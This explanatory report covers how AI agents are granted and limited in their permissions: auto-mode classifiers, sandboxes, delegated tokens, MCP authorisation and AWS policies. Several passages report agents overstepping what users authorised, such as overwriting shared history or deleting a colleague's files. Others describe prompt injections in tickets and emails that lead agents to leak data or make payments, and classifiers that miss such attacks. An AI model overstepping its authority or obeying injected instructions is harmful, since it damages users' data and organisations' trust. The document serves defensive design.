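In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents available from Anthropic and OpenAI in mid-2026. They found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they could barely inspect or control. They also surveyed 21 research proposals and found none that fully combined low effort for users, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that does not rely on a model's judgement.

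### Letting a classifier decide

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project folder without review. The classifier reviews most other actions using the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations, which could persuade the classifier to approve an action, and tool results, which could contain an attacker's instructions. A fast first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders any actions the first one flagged.

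In Anthropic's original tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 invented attempts to send data out, and 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. The last rate is only a rough estimate because it represents about nine misses. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

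Anthropic's later results are better. After Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked the classifier and Anthropic strengthened it, its miss rate on those synthetic attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. A second firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt-injection attempts against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Willison responded that he would like more independent confirmation. Attacks on the same models without auto mode succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time, so the test could show little about what the classifier added.

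Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so the manual sessions may have contained riskier work.

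Classifiers do much worse when the user doesn't state the limits of a task. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, and auto mode missed 81 per cent of the actions that went too far. One reason was that more than a third of all the changes were edits inside the project folder, which the classifier never checks. Even among the actions it did check, it missed 70.3 per cent of those that went too far.

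In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trace much of the trouble to unstated limits. They ran the same 128 tasks on three coding agents and collected 143 actions that went beyond what the user was entitled to change. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the agent tried to delete a colleague's. For 132 of the 143 actions, neither the request nor anything the agent had read contained the rule that the action broke. The researchers then added a sentence stating the limits and submitted the same actions to each product's checker again.

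| Product | Excess actions approved, original request | Excess actions approved, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the limits reduced both kinds of error, while switching to a stronger model did not reliably help. Stating the limits also changed what the agents tried to do. When all three repeated the tasks this way, they proposed no excess actions in 384 runs. However, the limits came from the benchmark's answer key, and a busy user would probably forget some.

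Some errors remained even with complete instructions. In one run, Codex's checker rated 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorised but approved 16 of them anyway, usually because the damage looked small or reversible. The checkers are also inconsistent. On three separate occasions, Claude Code's checker approved 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 excess actions.

### Setting a boundary first

A company can also reduce the number of permission requests. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that a sandbox cut them by 84 per cent in the company's internal use. The sandbox uses the operating system to limit which folders an agent can change and which servers it can reach, and the agent works within those limits without asking. The 84 per cent figure does not measure how much harm the sandbox prevented.

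OpenAI combines a sandbox with a classifier that reviews actions outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The classifier reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer route in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three. In a separate test on invented cases of overstepping, the classifier caught 90.3 per cent. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers have misled it into approving commands, and that it does not monitor what happens inside the sandbox.

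The remaining questions are about crossing the boundary, so a wrong answer can do more damage. In Claude Code, a tired user can let a command run outside the sandbox with one click. Anthropic built the first version of Cowork, its agent for general office work, with no component that could grant such an exception, because people who don't write code can't be expected to judge shell commands. The shop's support staff can't be expected to judge them either. If the agent's role in the order system excludes bulk exports, staff don't have to recognise a dangerous export request when they're tired after a long shift.

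### Decisions that still need a person

A boundary limits what an agent can do, but someone still has to agree that it may act for them. An employee, or somebody with authority over the account, has to approve the connection before the support agent can read the employee's mailbox. Someone also has to say what the job covers, since Yang and colleagues found that the checkers could not infer it reliably.

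Other choices depend on what a particular person wants. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) asked people to imagine training a future personal assistant and decide which data it could share with which apps. According to *PrivacySIM* (2026), which summarises the results from 203 Americans, the same person would share a type of data for one purpose and refuse it for another. Few requests got the same answer from everyone, so no default could have suited them all.

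When a customer's parcel arrives broken, the shop might offer a refund or a replacement. A staff member can judge the agent's request well if the screen shows the customer, the amount and the reason, and may have information about the case that the agent lacks. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. They also want users to be able to refuse one action without refusing the whole approach. When a staff member turns down a £40 refund, the agent needs to be told whether to suggest a smaller one or stop offering money.

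## Whose identity should an agent act under?

When the support agent looks up an order, the order system has to determine whose access rights apply. The shop can let the agent use the access of the employee who gave it the task, or give the agent its own account. It can also give the agent an identity that acts on behalf of a named employee, so that each request identifies both. The table compares these three arrangements for an employee called Maria.

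| | Agent uses Maria's access | Agent has its own account | Agent acts for Maria |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the agent reach? | Whatever Maria can, within the token's scopes | Whatever its role allows, whoever is asking | What Maria and the agent may both do, if the service checks both |
| Who appears in the log? | Maria | The agent | Maria and the agent |
| What happens when Maria leaves? | The agent stops working once her account closes and her tokens expire | The agent carries on, and needs a new owner if she was responsible for it | Her delegation ends, and the agent can still work for her colleagues |
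| Where can a confused deputy arise? | A hostile ticket exploits Maria's rights | A hostile ticket, or an employee with fewer rights, exploits the agent's rights | A hostile ticket exploits the rights that Maria and the agent share |

### Using the employee's access

*RFC 8693*, the internet standard for exchanging one token for another, calls this arrangement impersonation. The order system receives a token that identifies Maria, so it cannot tell the agent's requests from hers.

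Impersonation is easy to set up because the shop has already decided what Maria may do. If she can't open the payroll folder, neither can the agent, and nobody has to write a second set of rules. The shop can also restrict an impersonation token to certain scopes, a short period or a single use.

The main drawback of having an agent act under a user's identity is that it makes incidents harder to investigate. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains sign-in standards, reports that services often log an agent's actions as if the user had taken them. If the log shows that Maria refunded 40 orders in a minute, the manager has to work out whether she or an agent did it. Microsoft warns that such investigations can stall even with complete logs, because nobody settled whether the agent was using its own authority or a user's.

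Agents that operate a web browser make this worse. When an agent uses the order system's website through Maria's logged-in session, there may be no separate token whose permissions the shop could narrow. South considers it nearly impossible for a service to distinguish such an agent from the user.

### Giving the agent its own account

An account for software, usually called a service account, suits work that no particular employee starts, such as sorting tickets that arrive overnight. Microsoft recommends giving each agent a dedicated identity with a stated purpose and a named person responsible for it. If several agents share one secret, the log won't show which one acted, and revoking one agent's access becomes slow and incomplete.

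A service account also lets employees exceed their own rights. Suppose the agent can see the shop's wholesale orders but a trainee may not. The trainee asks the agent to summarise this month's largest orders, and the order system allows the lookup because it checks only the agent's permissions. Hardy's compiler failed in the same way, and this failure can happen without anyone hiding an instruction in a ticket.

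South advises keeping an agent's permissions consistent with those of the people who will see its output. That is hard in a shared chat channel, where members have different rights but everyone reads the same answer. The OpenID paper finds that no popular protocol supports an agent serving such a group. Until one does, a cautious organization would limit the agent in each channel to information that all members are allowed to see.

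### Acting on an employee's behalf

Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and its requests to the order system show that it is using authority from Maria. The trainee's request would then fail if the order system checked the trainee's rights as well as the agent's.

The token format does not guarantee this check. Jones and colleagues specify which identities a service may consider when deciding on access, but leave the decision to local policy. An order system that checks only Maria's name will treat a delegated token the same as an impersonation token. One that checks only the agent's name recreates the problem with the service account.

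Checking both Maria's rights and the agent's still allows any action that both are permitted to take. Each can look up any customer, so instructions in a hostile ticket could get the agent to disclose another customer's address. Delegation keeps the agent within Maria's rights, but it does not establish that she wanted this particular lookup.

### How the agent gets a delegated token

Maria first signs in through the shop's identity provider, the system that checks staff logins for all the shop's applications. The provider issues a signed token about her, which is the subject token in the later exchange because it identifies the person the agent is acting for.

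The agent's runtime, the environment its software runs in, then has to prove its identity. A password in a configuration file is weak proof, since anyone who copies the file can pose as the agent. South describes an alternative called SPIFFE, a standard format for software identities. With its companion system SPIRE, the infrastructure checks the running program, gives it a short-lived cryptographic identity document, and replaces that document automatically. The document can serve as the actor token.

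SPIFFE works best where the shop controls the machines, because the infrastructure has to confirm the program's identity. An outside company that receives the identity document can't inspect those machines. Even perfect proof that the support agent is running doesn't show whether a ticket has misled it. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend that this starting identity only let the agent request authority to act, which the system would grant after considering the user, the policy and the proposed action.

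The harness now sends both tokens to an authorisation server, which issues access tokens, along with a request for permission to read orders. The server validates them and decides whether this agent may act for Maria. To decide, it can use a "may_act" field in her token, if there is one, which identifies who may act for her. Jones and colleagues note that if the harness sends only Maria's token, the result can only be impersonation.

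The server should also authenticate whoever makes the request. Otherwise, a thief with one of Maria's tokens could exchange it for tokens to other services. The user's identity needs proof as well, a step that AWS's sample role for AgentCore lets a caller skip.

The request should name the service where the agent will use the new token. *RFC 8707* defines a "resource" field for this purpose, and the authorisation server can then limit the token's audience to that service. Most access tokens work for anyone who holds them, so without an audience limit, a dishonest operator of the ticket system could take the token the agent sent and use it to access the order system.

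A token with several audiences has the same weakness, since each service that receives it can use it at all the others. In an example from Campbell and colleagues, a user approves access to a calendar and an address book together, and the application then obtains a separate token for each that works only there. They also recommend that the audience name the customer's own area when a service hosts many customers. If the order system serves hundreds of shops, the audience should identify this shop's account, so that a token from one shop fails at another.

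Finally, the token needs to expire quickly. One example token in RFC 8693 lasts a minute. A short lifetime matters because the exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If the shop cancels Maria's sign-in token, the agent's order token will generally keep working until it expires, unless the shop has built a way to cancel that too.

OpenAI adds a stage to this process. When an employee gives an agent work, the system creates a task, often represented by its own token. The task token is tied to the employee and the agent's runtime, and can specify the permitted purpose and scope. The harness exchanges it for short-lived credentials, each for a particular service and action. If Maria has asked the agent to sort tickets, the authorisation server can refuse to issue a refund credential, so the order system never receives the refund request.

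### What the order system receives

A common format for these tokens is the JSON Web Token, a signed set of named fields. Here is a simplified, decoded version of the support agent's token:

```json
{
  "iss": "shop-authorisation-server",
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" },
  "aud": "order-system/this-shop",
  "scope": "orders:read",
  "iat": "10:00",
  "exp": "10:05"
}
```

A real token would use longer identifiers and give times as a count of seconds. The signature lets the order system detect any change to the fields, so the agent cannot turn "orders:read" into "orders:refund". The order system must then act on each field.

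| Field | Meaning | What could happen if the order system ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| iss (issuer) | The server that issued the token | It might accept a token from a server the shop doesn't trust |
| sub (subject) | The person the agent is acting for | The agent could read orders that Maria may not see |
| act (actor) | The software using the token | The log would name only Maria, and the agent's own limits would not apply |
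| aud (audience) | The service, and the shop's account there, that may accept the token | A token meant for another service would work here |
| scope | The kinds of access granted | A token for reading could also issue refunds |
| iat and exp | When the token was issued and when it expires | A stolen token would keep working |

The token doesn't record which order the agent needs or why. If a hostile ticket contains a request for another customer's order at 10:03, every field in the token is still correct. Surapani and colleagues point out that ordinary scopes also don't specify how many times the agent may use them or whether access should end with the task. An OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can add structured details such as a single order number, but something outside the token still has to determine the right number.

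### Handing work to another agent

Agents increasingly pass parts of a job to other agents, and can fail to pass on the limits on that job. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user lets an agent summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains hidden text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user allowed only reading. The sub-agent has a valid payment credential, so the payment service accepts the request. The service can identify the caller but can't trace the request back to the email.

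Suppose the support agent asks a sub-agent to find out why a parcel is late. Maria can read orders, issue refunds and export records, while the support agent can only read orders. The sub-agent only needs to read the delivery status of one parcel, for perhaps a minute. It should get a new token that grants only this access, and never receive the support agent's token.

Narrowing the sub-agent's access matters because it has less information about the job. It may have received only a one-line summary of a long conversation, so it has little basis for detecting an instruction that conflicts with what Maria wanted. It also reads new material, such as the courier's web page, that could itself contain instructions. If it can access only one delivery record, a misled sub-agent can do little damage in the order system.

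In the new token, Maria remains the subject and the sub-agent becomes the actor. The support agent is nested one level inside the sub-agent's entry, as a previous actor. An investigator can therefore see the whole chain, but the nesting does not limit the sub-agent's rights. Jones and colleagues state that services must ignore previous actors when deciding on access. If the sub-agent's token includes a refund scope, the order system may issue a refund that the support agent could never have obtained itself.

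The authorisation server therefore has to grant fewer rights at each step. The standard recommends scopes and short lifetimes to limit abuse of delegated rights, but it doesn't require each token to be narrower than the last. If a shop adopts token exchange and assumes that rights will shrink automatically, they could grow instead, even with a detailed record of each exchange.

South compares this method with tokens called macaroons and Biscuits, which the holder can restrict without contacting the issuer. The support agent could add "this parcel only" to its own token and pass the restricted version to the sub-agent. This avoids a delay at each step and suits agents that create many sub-agents. But once restricted copies have spread, the shop cannot immediately cancel them all, whereas an authorisation server can at least stop issuing new tokens. The paper suggests limiting how many operations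 a credential allows, because an agent can do a lot in the few minutes before a token expires.

Restrictions also work only if the receiving service can interpret them. An order system that doesn't recognize a "this parcel only" condition can't apply it. It should refuse the token, which is safe but prevents the sub-agent from doing its task. Surapani and colleagues describe newer designs that tie each token to a single action and carry proof of the delegation chain behind it. They regard these as early proposals that depend on tool operators adopting a shared vocabulary.

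### What MCP requires

*Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) sets out the current rules for connectors. It is part of the protocol version released on 28 July, which WorkOS (2026), a company that sells sign-in software, still described as current in September. Authorisation is optional in the protocol, and the rules cover only connectors reached over the web. A connector that runs on the user's machine and communicates through standard input and output takes its credentials from its environment instead.

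Where a connector does use these rules, they cover audience binding well. The client, the software connecting the agent to the server, must name the server it wants a token for. The server must reject tokens issued for any other server and must not pass the client's token on to another service. If the shop's order connector needs to call a courier's system, it must obtain a separate token for that call. In 2025 South found that connectors often relied on custom arrangements for this second connection, so a connector may accept a carefully limited token but use a much broader credential to reach the service behind it.

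The rule about naming the server dates from June 2025, but WorkOS reports that both this step and the server's audience check are still widely omitted. Even when a client follows the rule, the token is bound to the named server only if the authorisation server supports such binding, according to Model Context Protocol guidance (2026). A buyer can test this by presenting a token meant for one connector to another and checking that the second refuses it.

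The way the Model Context Protocol (MCP) handles scopes partly works against least privilege. A client should begin with the scopes the server lists as required. If the agent later attempts an action that needs more, the server rejects the request and lists the missing scopes, and the client can request a new token. That request should also include the scopes the client requested before, so that the agent doesn't lose access partway through a job. An agent that reads orders in the morning and gets approval for one refund at noon may therefore hold both scopes all afternoon. A short token lifetime helps only if the client doesn't request the same broad set again.

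### Letting the company approve the connection

In standard MCP, each employee approves each connection. The Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension moves that decision to the employer. In *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, Carleton (2026) announced on 18 June that the extension was stable and that Anthropic, Microsoft and the identity provider Okta were adopting it.

Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* sets out the steps. Maria signs in to an application such as Claude with her work account. The application asks the identity provider for permission to connect to the ticket system on her behalf, and the identity provider checks the shop's policy, which might require her to belong to the support group. If the policy allows the connection, the identity provider issues a signed grant, which the application exchanges for an ordinary access token at the ticket system's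 authorisation server. Otherwise, the application gets no token.

Engineers call the grant an ID-JAG and the wider arrangement Cross App Access. Archestra, which sells software for managing agents, says the grant specifies the user, the application, the target service and the permitted scopes. It does not replace the service's own tokens. For example, the workplace software company Atlassian, which offers the feature in private beta, validates the grant and then issues an access token with its own scopes.

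This removes a permission prompt that employees might have approved without reading, and gives the decision to someone who can consider the whole company. But an administrator's mistake affects more people, because adding a connector to the wrong group gives it to every member at once.

Removing a departing employee's access also becomes easier, though it may not happen as quickly as the documentation implies. The Model Context Protocol states that withdrawing an employee's access at the identity provider takes effect immediately in every application. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* makes the more cautious claim that administrators can shorten the life of access tokens so that a departing employee's access expires soon. If Atlassian issued Maria a one-hour token at 9:55 and the shop removed her at 10:00, the token could work until 10:55 unless Atlassian also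 learned of the change and cancelled it.

Few connectors supported the extension at first. Anthropic introduced its version as a beta with Okta as the only identity provider and seven companies offering compatible connectors. About six weeks later, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 950 MCP servers in the company's directory. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is still standardising the grant, according to Ngiam, who writes for a company that sells tools for managing MCP.

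The extension also doesn't fully identify the agent. The grant can show that Claude is connecting for Maria, but she might use Claude for a chat, a scheduled job and a support agent, all under the same application name. South considers this kind of client identifier too weak to identify an agent. A shop that wants to stop only one of the three needs a more specific identifier.

### Identities made for agents

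Engineers have begun to draft standards for that more specific identity. In August 2026 OpenAI cited version 03 of "AI Agent Authentication and Authorization" by Kasselman and others, and described it as an individual draft, meaning a proposal submitted to the IETF that is not an IETF standard. According to Surapani and colleagues, the proposal treats agents as software workloads with delegated authority and stresses that information about the user must be kept for later access decisions and audits.

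*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses a smaller gap. The "act" field has existed since RFC 8693, but the standards that use it have no common way to represent a delegated actor across different kinds of token, or to mark whether the actor is a person, a service or an AI agent. Two companies can therefore both support delegation but be unable to interpret each other's tokens. The April version of this draft was due to expire on 1 November 2026.

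Identity companies have released products for managing agents before any agreement was reached. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID and a comparable product from Okta let a company register, approve and audit agents much as it manages staff accounts. In October 2025 South found that these systems used proprietary designs and worked together poorly. If an agent needs a separate identity in each vendor's system, administrators have more accounts to review and are more likely to miss one when they shut the agent down.

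Shutting an agent down takes more than cancelling its current token, because if its registration survives, the agent or someone who has taken it over may be able to obtain another. South recommends deleting the identity itself and telling every connected service to remove that identity from its access lists. Companies use the SCIM standard to create and remove staff accounts across many services, and an experimental extension would let them do the same for agents.

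### Separate principal or extension of the user?

OpenAI holds that a company must give its agents distinct identities and not treat them as workforce identities. An agent may be closely tied to one or more employees, but its identity should also reflect the software, the runtime and the task. South takes a similar position on accountability and wants explicit delegation to replace impersonation. South nevertheless expects that, in the near term, businesses will most likely use an improved service account with the agent's model, provider and version attached.

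Anthropic leaves the question more open. It asks whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit the user's permissions, and suggests that the answer may be "a blend of the two." Its office agent, Cowork, already combines them. Each session receives its own token with a reduced set of the user's rights, and Anthropic can revoke that token without revoking the user's.

Cowork's design suggests the disagreement is smaller than it first appears, because an agent can get its rights from Maria and still appear in the log under its own name. The remaining dispute is whether the agent should start with Maria's rights and have some removed, or start with none and have them added as needed.

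The identity an agent acts under should probably depend on whose resources it is using. If Maria wants help with her own mailbox, her rights are the natural starting point, but a permanent right to read her mail would let the agent read it when she had asked for nothing. The overnight ticket sorter works for the whole team, so it would be odd for it to depend on Maria's account and stop when she resigns. An agent that does both kinds of work should switch identities between them, and the log should record which one it used.

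Separate identities do add administrative work, because somebody has to register each agent, keep the record of its owner current and eventually delete it. Surapani and colleagues warn that a burdensome process will drive staff to run unregistered agents on personal logins or shared keys, which leaves the company with less control than before. Microsoft suggests limiting the work by keeping a stable identity for each agent and making its additional rights temporary, instead of creating a new identity for every task.

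For the support agent, delegation is the better default when an employee starts the work. For the overnight sorting, the shop can use a service account with a role limited to that job. But the order system may not support delegated tokens, and many older services accept only an API key. South describes a gateway that checks the agent's detailed token and then contacts the service with an API key. The service's log will show only the gateway's key, so the gateway has to check Maria's rights and record who asked for what.

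## How are an agent's rights cut to what its job needs?

A separate identity limits the support agent only once someone decides what that identity may do. In AWS, administrators record those decisions in policies, documents that list actions and the resources they apply to. Several policies can apply to one request, and an administrator who misunderstands how they combine can leave an agent with unintended rights.

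### How AWS decides a request

AWS refuses every request that no policy allows, except from the account's root user, who starts with full access. A policy can also contain an explicit denial, and AWS (2025) states that a denial overrides any permission. Four kinds of policy commonly affect an agent that runs under a role:

- The role's own policy grants rights.
- A permissions boundary, which a security team attaches to the role, sets the most that the role's policy can grant. It grants nothing itself.
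- A session policy narrows the role for one temporary session. Software supplies it when requesting the session's credentials.
- Organisation-wide limits cover whole AWS accounts, restricting either the principals in an account or access to its resources.

In the ordinary case, the agent can do only what all four allow and none denies:

```
effective rights = (role ∩ boundary ∩ session ∩ organisation) − explicit denials
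```

The symbol ∩ stands for the actions that the lists have in common.

Suppose the shop runs its ticket and order systems in its own AWS account. An administrator gave the agent's role broad rights so that several tools could share it. For the overnight sorting job, the agent's software adds a session policy that allows three actions.

| Request | Role's policy | Boundary | Session policy | Organisation's limit | Result |
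|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a ticket | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allowed |
| Read an order | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allowed |
| Save a draft reply | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allowed |
| Issue a refund | Allows | Allows | No rule | Allows | Refused by the session policy |
| Delete a ticket | Allows | No rule | No rule | Allows | Refused by the boundary |
| Export the customer list | Allows | Allows | No rule | Denies | Refused by the organisation's limit |
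| Create a staff account | No rule | No rule | No rule | Allows | Refused by the role's policy |

AWS first looks for explicit denials, then checks the organisation's limits, the role's policy, the permissions boundary and the session policy, in that order. The last column shows the first policy that stops the request.

The role grants six actions and the agent ends up with three. Only the session policy blocks refunds, so if a programmer forgets to include it, the agent can issue them. It still can't delete tickets or export the customer list.

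### When a resource has its own policy

The formula above does not cover every case. Some AWS resources, such as storage buckets and stored secrets, can have their own policy naming who may use them. Within one account, permission from either the principal's own policy or the resource's policy is usually enough.

The remaining limits depend on whom the resource's policy names. If it names the agent's role, the boundary and the session policy still apply. If it names the agent's particular session, AWS allows the action even when the role's policy, the boundary and the session policy have no rule permitting it. Explicit denials and the organisation's limits apply either way. With ∪ standing for everything on either list, the two cases are:

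```
resource names the role:
((role ∪ resource) ∩ boundary ∩ session ∩ organisation) − explicit denials

resource names the session:
(((role ∩ boundary ∩ session) ∪ resource) ∩ organisation) − explicit denials
```

AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the example of an employee called Nikhil, whose boundary explicitly denies access to a bucket of logs and has no rule about stored secrets. If a colleague adds policies to the bucket and to a secret that grant Nikhil access directly, he can read the secret, but AWS still blocks him from writing to the bucket. Nikhil has a user account and the agent has a role session, but AWS treats direct grants to them the same way here.

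Leaving an action out of a boundary therefore does not reliably forbid it. In the table, only missing permissions prevent the agent from deleting tickets, so a policy on the ticket store that named the agent's session could allow deletion. Exports are explicitly denied, so the same mistake would not allow them.

### Who can narrow a session

In its guidance on agents, AWS recommends treating the role's permissions as the maximum and requesting a narrower session for each tool. When the support agent looks up an order, its code would request temporary credentials with a session policy that allows only reading orders. A session policy can limit the role's rights for that session but cannot add any.

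This works only if the company controls the code of the agent or its connector. An off-the-shelf coding assistant uses whatever credentials its configuration contains, so the company has to set the limits before the assistant starts, through a narrow role, a boundary and organisation-wide rules. A buyer who installs a finished container from a marketplace is probably in the same position.

Even in a custom agent, the session policy depends on the code that requests it. AWS does not require a session policy, and a session without one gets everything the role and boundary both allow. An agent that can run its own commands with its starting credentials may be able to request that wider session itself. The boundary stays attached to the role whatever the agent's code does, so it is the better place for firm limits.

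### Designing a role around a task

Agents' roles tend to grow over time. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a "Reader" role because it is quick to set up and the first job only involves reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, which requires write access. The team grants a broader role than the new job needs instead of redesigning the original one.

AWS describes the same pattern, in which agents that started as read-only gradually gain write and delete rights across several services. Neither company says how often this happens.

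AWS advises customers to assume that an agent could use any right they grant it. An engineer with administrator rights might never delete live data, because she recognises it. An agent with the same role, asked to clear out temporary files, might mistake live data for them and delete it. An administrator should therefore consider how much damage a role would allow, as well as what the job needs.

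Microsoft recommends basing roles on small units of work, such as creating a draft ticket, instead of on teams. It also recommends limiting each role by operation, resource and data, and making higher privileges temporary. For the support agent, the limits might be:

- Action: the agent can read orders but not refund or export them.
- Resource: it can read this year's orders but not the archive.
- Data label: it cannot open records labelled as containing payment details.
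- Time: its access to the overnight queue ends when the shift does.

Surapani and colleagues would also limit the inputs a tool accepts and the data it returns. A refund tool could reject any amount over £40, and an order lookup could return the delivery status without the customer's home address. Withholding the address is useful even if the agent never misbehaves, because it can't leak an address it never received.

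An ordinary role cannot easily limit an agent to the orders of the customer who wrote the ticket. A rule based on attributes can, by comparing the customer number on the ticket with the one on the order. But Surapani and colleagues warn that such rules depend on trustworthy attributes, and that the model being controlled may be supplying them. The order system must get the customer number from the ticket system rather than from the agent, because a hostile ticket can persuade the agent to give another customer's number.

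Microsoft also recommends different roles, or different tools, for reading and writing. The support agent could use one role to read tickets and orders and another to save drafts. This separation does little if both roles are always active. Surapani and colleagues propose that an agent that has read untrusted content should need fresh authorisation to write in the same session. The support agent would then need a check before nearly every draft, since it reads customers' text all day. The check could be automatic for drafts, with staff approving refunds.

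The people who deploy an agent need different rights from the agent itself. Deployment can involve creating roles, storage and other cloud resources, but the running agent doesn't need the right to create roles. AWS says no single least-privilege policy fits every project deployed with its command-line tool, and advises against broad deployment permissions in production.

### Extra rights for a short time

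Some jobs occasionally need a right that would be dangerous to grant permanently. For these, security engineers use temporary elevation, also called just-in-time access. The support agent normally has a read-only role. When a parcel arrives broken and a staff member approves a £30 refund, the system activates a refund role, limited to that order, for five minutes, then returns the agent to the read-only role.

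Microsoft recommends making that return automatic, because temporary access without an expiry becomes permanent in practice. Its identity service, Entra, also offers access packages for agents in preview. Microsoft says these combine permissions, roles and access to resources in one approval process, and that each assignment has a time limit.

A credential's time limit does not always match the task. Surapani and colleagues use the term "authorization decay" for rights that were appropriate when granted but no longer are. The customer may withdraw the refund request after two minutes, but the credential works for three more. A call may also become wrong as a job proceeds, even if it made sense at the first step.

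AWS points out that an agent can make thousands of calls in seconds, so the shop should also limit the refund role to one order, one amount and one use. The shop should require elevation only for actions such as refunds and exports, because requiring it for every order lookup would bring back approval fatigue.

### Short tool lists can still be broad

Microsoft recommends giving an agent a fixed, reviewed set of tools, with an explicit allowlist for high-impact operations. But an agent with few tools can still do a great deal. AWS runs an MCP server that gives agents access to more than 15,000 AWS operations, and one of its tools can carry out any of them. Removing every other tool would barely reduce what an agent could do. A command-line tool has the same problem. With tools this general, the rights attached to the agent's identity determine which operations succeed.

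### Rights that are safe singly

Microsoft warns that an agent with access to email, files, tickets and a code repository can combine data across those systems and take actions that nobody authorised as a whole, even if each connection looks low-risk on its own.

Suppose the support agent can read four private sources: tickets, orders, customer records and staff documents. It can also send information out in three ways: email, replies on the shop's public forum and requests to websites. Anything it reads could leave through any channel, so there are 4 × 3 = 12 possible disclosure paths. Removing one channel leaves eight paths, while removing one source leaves nine. If someone later connects a fourth channel, such as a messaging app, the original twelve paths become sixteen.

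A manager who reviews the connectors one at a time never sees these paths, because each path combines two permissions that look reasonable alone. The count shows where a cut would remove the most paths, but it doesn't measure danger, since emailing the whole customer list is far worse than revealing one order number. The shop might start by cutting web requests, which the sorting job doesn't need and which limits on network destinations can block.

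Some rights let their holder create other rights. In another part of AWS's boundary example, an administrator, María, lets her colleague Zhang create user accounts only if he attaches a boundary she has written. If he forgets, AWS refuses to create the account. But he can still create a user who can open storage that he cannot, so AWS concludes that María is effectively trusting him with that storage. An agent that sets up staff accounts or cloud servers needs the same scrutiny.

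Combined access can also cause harm when no data leaves the company. Surapani and colleagues describe a personal assistant that reads someone's calendar, location, email and contacts, and could infer a relationship that no single source reveals. They compare this with an older attack on databases, in which someone works out a protected fact from the answers to several harmless-looking statistical questions. Database designers responded by auditing queries or adding noise to the results, but these defences don't transfer well to an agent that combines free text from many tools. Blocking outbound channels would not help if the person asking the agent is the one who should not learn the answer.

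### Permissions spread across several agents

Dividing a job between agents can hide a dangerous combination of rights. Suppose one agent reads tickets and marks deserving refunds as approved, and a second agent pays every refund marked approved. Neither agent can both approve and pay a refund, but a hostile ticket that misleads the first agent still results in a payment.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such pairs before a company deploys them. The method draws a link from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. It keeps only the links that span a large enough distance within the organisation. The distance between two resources is:

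```
distance = sensitivity × 2^−(2d + 1)
```

Here d is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources in a tree of the company's divisions, where the top has depth 0. The further apart two resources are in the company, the smaller d is and the larger the distance. Sensitivity is a multiplier between 1 and 2, and the calculation uses the higher of the two resources' values.

In Parisel's example, one agent writes wire transfers and a queue of signing approvals. Both resources belong to Finance, which has depth 2. With a multiplier of 1.75, the distance between them is about 0.055. A second agent reads the same queue and a software release file in Engineering. The smallest unit containing Finance and Engineering has depth 1, so the distance between these two resources is about 0.219. The example allows each agent a maximum of 0.5, and both pass, even after the method adds the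 rights that the first could reach through the second.

The method still flags the pair because the first agent can influence the second through the queue. An approval in the queue can release the file that the second agent reads, so the first agent controls the second's access to that file.

This result depends heavily on numbers someone must choose. Parisel's example sets the minimum distance for a link at 0.21875, exactly the distance between the wire transfers and the release file, so a slightly higher minimum would have missed the pair. The method also ignores the order and timing of actions, and treats reading and deleting the same resource as zero distance apart. Parisel gives no data from real deployments and presents a flagged pair as something to review. A small company could get some of the benefit without the arithmetic by listing what each agent writes and which other agents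 read it.

### What existing mechanisms leave open

The review by Surapani and colleagues, which draws on 89 sources, sets out seven requirements for authorising agents. It rates ten kinds of mechanism against each one, then does the same for some complete arrangements, including Amazon Bedrock Agents, an AWS platform for running agents, and MCP with OAuth.

| Requirement | Meaning | Best of the ten mechanisms | MCP with OAuth | Bedrock Agents |
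|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | An investigator can trace each action back to a person | Substantial | Partial | Substantial |
| Explicit delegation | A record states what the agent may do, for what purpose and for how long | Substantial | Substantial | Partial |
| Narrowing | No agent passes on more rights than it received | Complete | None | None |
| Limits on accumulated access | The task limits what the agent can learn by combining tools | Partial | None | None |
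| Time limits | Rights end with the task, and someone can revoke them sooner | Substantial | Substantial | Substantial |
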